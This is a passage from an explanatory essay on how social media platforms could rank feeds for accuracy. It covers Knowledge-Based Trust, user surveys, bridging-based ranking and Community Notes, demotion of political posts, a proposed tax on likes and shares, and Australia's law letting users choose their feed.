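The need to retain users gives companies a reason to demote clickbait, but not everything their critics object to. Cunningham writes that demoting abuse or hyper-partisan politics often loses users. Platforms do it anyway, partly to satisfy advertisers and regulators, and moderation often makes up around 5% of their total costs. A company that added quality scores only when they paid for themselves would probably not demote the most popular political falsehoods.

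### Scoring websites by their facts

Many quality scores for links are based on the website the link leads to. Facebook has used a site's "click gap", which depends on how much traffic the site gets from outside Facebook, and its centrality, which depends on links from other well-connected sites. Google's search engine became known for a similar count of links. But links are also a kind of popularity, and gossip sites have many of them.

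In 2015, Google researchers led by Xin Luna Dong proposed scoring websites by whether their facts were correct. Their paper, *Knowledge-Based Trust*, describes software that extracts simple statements, such as a person's nationality, from web pages. The software estimates which statements are true from the reliability of the sites that contain them, and estimates how reliable each site is from how many of its statements seem to be true. It repeats both steps until the estimates settle. It also estimates how often it has misread a page, so that its mistakes don't count against the site.

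The researchers applied this to 2.8 billion statements and scored 119 million pages. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 ranked in the top 15% of websites by links, but all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy. Google said at the time that this was research it had no specific plans to use. Its search engine instead uses labels from paid raters, who follow a guide of about 200 pages.

The method suits facts that many sites state and few dispute. A new claim about a vaccine has no such record to compare it with, and a site could earn a high score by listing thousands of birthplaces correctly, then publish a false story about heart damage. Many posts in a feed don't link to a website, but language models could help by reading the post itself. Participants in the 2024 workshop expected generative AI to make quality labels cheaper and more comprehensive, but hadn't worked out how much of the judgement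 should stay with people.

### Asking users about posts

Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys about individual posts. YouTube, for example, asks some viewers what they thought of a video and trains a model on their answers to predict how everyone else would answer. The ranker can use that prediction as it would a predicted click. If the platform chooses at random whom to ask, the survey is also harder to game than a like button, because a troll farm can't choose to be surveyed.

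These predictions are weak. One platform reported a correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for only 4% of the variation in answers. But selection magnifies the effect of a weak correlation, whether positive or negative. If a feed showed only the 5% of posts with the best predicted answers, users would rate those posts about 0.41 standard deviations above average.

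It is less clear that surveys favour the truth. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether users were likely to call them "worth your time", and views of misinformation fell by 12%. But in Cunningham's experience, people often call misinformation "informative" and "worth my time". Both could be right, because adding predicted survey answers to the ranking reduces the relative influence of predicted comments and shares. Misinformation can then lose views even if it does well in surveys, as long as it does even better on predicted comments and shares.

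The wording of survey questions also affects the answers. People nearly always give a 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, so YouTube once offered mostly flattering options, from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". Platforms get different answers depending on whether they ask if a post makes the user angry or if it would make other people angry. A company can therefore choose a question that gives the result it wants.

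A quick way to reject a post may be more useful than a long survey. Facebook puts a small X in the corner of each post, and in 2022 it tested a ranking that used predictions of who would press such buttons. Users rated the posts they saw 3.3% higher on "worth your time" and 3.9% higher on helping them understand political issues, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8 to 10%. People also press these buttons to hurt accounts they dislike, so some platforms limit how much these signals count. Like the feed built from Twitter users' stated preferences, a ranking based on dislikes can remove true posts that users don't want to see.

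### Approval from people who usually disagree

Another approach is to look at who approves of a post as well as how many people do. Researchers call this bridging-based ranking. Suppose 900 left-leaning and 100 right-leaning users rate two posts, one of them an attack on the right and the other a doctor's explanation of a vaccine trial:

| | Left-leaning users who approve | Right-leaning users who approve | Overall approval | Approval with each side counted equally |
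|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the right | 80% | 0% | 72% | 40% |
| Doctor's explanation | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The attack wins a simple vote because more voters are on the left, but it loses when each side counts equally. A stricter version would use the lower of the two sides' ratings, which would give the attack zero.

Community Notes, a system on X in which users write short corrections to other people's posts, works on a similar principle. It doesn't ask raters for their party. It looks for the division that best explains their past ratings and estimates where each rater stands on it. Roughly:

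rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

If only one side likes a note, the last term accounts for most of its good ratings and the helpfulness score stays low. X shows a note publicly only if its helpfulness score is high enough. The score does not determine the order of posts in the feed.

The evidence that bridging finds better material is fairly good. In 2020 Facebook's researchers found that comments which engaged a politically mixed audience were much better than those which engaged people on one side. There was less engagement with bullying, and the language was more respectful. In 2022 Twitter's researchers found that notes with diverse support scored higher on both helpfulness and correcting false information. The Facebook result is a correlation, and polite comments aren't necessarily accurate.

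Community Notes is slow, however. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025), Slaughter and colleagues tracked about 40,000 posts for which users had proposed notes. After a note appeared, a post got 46% fewer reposts than similar posts without one. Over a post's whole life, the reduction was only about 12%. These figures imply that roughly three quarters of the reposts came before the note.

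Coverage is also poor. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found in 2025 that more than 90% of the notes people write are never published. Many probably shouldn't be, because they are duplicates, jokes or arguments. But the rule also holds back accurate notes that one side dislikes. If supporters of one party don't believe a vaccine is safe, an accurate note about its safety may never get enough of their votes. In July 2025 X began a pilot that let AI programs write notes. This can produce notes faster, but people on both sides still have to agree on them.

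Bridging also can't detect an error that both sides share. It is most useful when the two sides would believe different falsehoods, because each can then reject the other's.

### Ranking politics differently

Facebook has also tried changing the weights for certain subjects. In 2020 it reduced the downstream credit for civic and health posts, and in 2021 it removed all the weight on predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts. Two other platforms at the workshop said they also rank civic and health posts differently.

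The invented example of a sober report and a provocative falsehood shows why this could help. With the 2018 points, the falsehood scored 1.09 and the report 0.30. Removing the points for comments and reshares would put the report ahead, 0.10 to 0.04, without anyone having to decide which of them was true.

But both scores have fallen, so a holiday photo that scored 0.25 would now rank above the report instead of below it. Changing the weights for one subject pushes that whole subject down the feed unless the company adds something back to the scores. The change also depends on software to recognise political posts, and that software had missed many civic posts in the countries Facebook considered most at risk.

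The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that when Facebook tested a much broader demotion of political posts, views of high-quality news publishers fell more than views of outlets that users trusted less. Complaints about misinformation rose, and Facebook dropped the plan. The test result conflicts with the later study of 40 news organisations, in which low-quality sources lost the most reactions between 2021 and 2024. The test and the study used different measures over different periods, so it is hard to say whether demoting politics made the remaining news more reliable.

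In February 2024 Meta announced that Instagram and Threads would stop recommending political posts from accounts people didn't follow, unless they asked for them. It reversed course in January 2025. Zuckerberg said that users wanted political content again, and that Facebook would again treat political posts from accounts people followed more like any other posts, ranking them by engagement signals such as likes and views. He also announced that Meta would end its professional fact-checking programme in the United States and replace it with a version of Community Notes, the system used on X, where notes usually arrive late.

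Iyer would prefer to replace the engagement weights with something better, not just remove them. Removing the reward for provocative political posts would address the complaints publishers and parties made to Facebook, but it wouldn't give them a reason to write good posts.

### A tax on likes and shares

Germano and colleagues propose changing what is profitable instead of telling platforms how to rank. They would charge the platform an amount τ for each like or share, so that its profit becomes:

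profit = total engagement − τ × number of likes and shares

They argue that a higher tax would lead the platform to put less weight on likes and shares (η in their model) and therefore to show more accurate items. The government wouldn't have to judge any post or inspect the algorithm.

In the simplest version of the model, though, the tax either leaves η at its maximum or pushes it to zero, because η raises engagement only through likes and shares. Suppose each like is worth one cent to the platform and a higher η would bring 50 more likes. With a tax of half a cent per like, the platform would still gain 25 cents, so it would raise η as far as it could. With a tax of two cents, it would lose 50 cents, so it would set η to zero. A real platform might respond more gradually if each additional like were worth less to it than the last.

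The tax would also fall on accurate posts. A doctor's explanation that thousands of people shared would cost the platform more than a false story that nobody noticed. Germano and colleagues suggest taxing only subjects such as politics and health, because in their model likes from people with ordinary views on entertainment improve the ranking. But someone would have to decide which posts count as political. They also warn that a platform might respond by personalising its feeds more, which in the model raises engagement and polarisation. The platform could also switch to an untaxed measure, such as watch time.

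The proposal is theoretical, and the model doesn't estimate what rate would work. The paper mentions simpler approximations, such as limiting the adverts a platform can sell around posts that spread very widely.

### Letting users choose the feed

Governments have so far been more interested in giving users a choice of feed than in taxes. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer a version of their recommendations that isn't based on profiling the user. In October 2025, a court in Amsterdam ruled that Meta had to keep Dutch users' choice of such a feed, after the campaign group Bits of Freedom complained that Meta's apps kept switching people back to the profiled one.

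Australia's law grew out of a campaign for a stronger rule. The activist Chanel Contos wanted platforms to show a chronological feed of followed accounts unless users asked for recommendations (Angus and Nagappa, *Australians could soon be able to choose what appears*). No country required this when The Greek Herald covered the campaign in *Chanel Contos calls for opt-in algorithms to protect young people online*. Most experts would also have preferred recommendations to be off by default, according to Pearlman (2026) in *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out*.

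The government instead decided to make platforms ask users which feed they want, and called this a "neutral choice" (Secomb, *Anika Wells’ social media algorithm laws questioned*). The app must then open on that feed every time. Parliament has given the communications minister the power to write the detailed rules. GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) points out that the choice determines which accounts supply the posts but not the order of the posts. Unless the rules forbid it, a platform could show someone only posts from accounts she follows and still rank those posts by predicted comments.

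An internal Meta document from 2021 suggests how much the default matters. Only 0.72% of users turned on a control that hides like counts when it was off by default, while 35% left it on when it was on by default. Requiring users to choose will probably produce a result between those of a default that favours recommendations and one that doesn't.

Brooke Nickel, a public health researcher quoted in Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* (2026), welcomed the Australian plan as protection against misleading health claims. It could plausibly protect people from strangers' claims, which a feed of followed accounts would mostly leave out. But people who follow an anti-vaccine page would still see its posts, and chronological feeds on Facebook in 2020 contained more content from untrustworthy sources than ranked feeds did. Letting people choose their feed is easier to defend as a way to give them control than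 as a way to make what they read more accurate.

Users may soon have finer controls than the feeds that outsiders build on Bluesky. In December 2025 Instagram launched Your Algorithm, which lets people type in topics they want to see more or less of, according to Mediaweek. Stray expects people to be able to tell a feed in plain language that it is depressing and ask for something happier. The workshop participants were less sure that users who rarely press a button would write whole sentences. Such controls also wouldn't necessarily make a feed more accurate, since a person could use them to ask for more posts about vaccine injuries.

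### Who decides what is true?

Opponents of ranking for truth ask who would judge what is true. Australia's opposition leader, Angus Taylor, called the country's new online safety law "a blank check for political censorship" and promised to repeal it if he wins the 2028 election, as ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026) reports. The US ambassador, David Brat, warned that vaguely defined harms and fines of up to 5% of global revenue would push platforms to censor lawful speech. Both objected to the law's wider duty to prevent harm. Letting users choose their feed doesn't require anyone to judge a post, which may be one reason it appeals to governments.

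The worry about platforms judging what is true is reasonable. In February 2021 Facebook began removing claims that COVID-19 was man-made, and in May it stopped, citing ongoing investigations into the origin of the virus. Facebook had acted with more confidence than the evidence allowed. If one newspaper wrongly leaves out a claim, readers can find it in another, but a platform can hide a claim from hundreds of millions of people at once.

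Iyer replies that "not making a choice is still a choice." He argues that ranking political and health posts by engagement isn't the natural state of things and tends to turn them into entertainment. He is right that no ranking is neutral. When Facebook gave a comment 30 times as many points as a like, it favoured some kinds of post over others, just as a penalty for unreliable websites would.

His reply doesn't show that platforms are good judges of truth. A company can admit that its weights are a choice and still be bad at telling which claims about a virus are correct. The remedies also differ in how much judgment they require. A platform has to identify political posts to stop rewarding comments on them, and it has to know who usually disagrees with whom to use bridging. Only fact-checks and accuracy scores require someone to judge a particular claim false, and those are the remedies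 that can correct a falsehood both sides believe.
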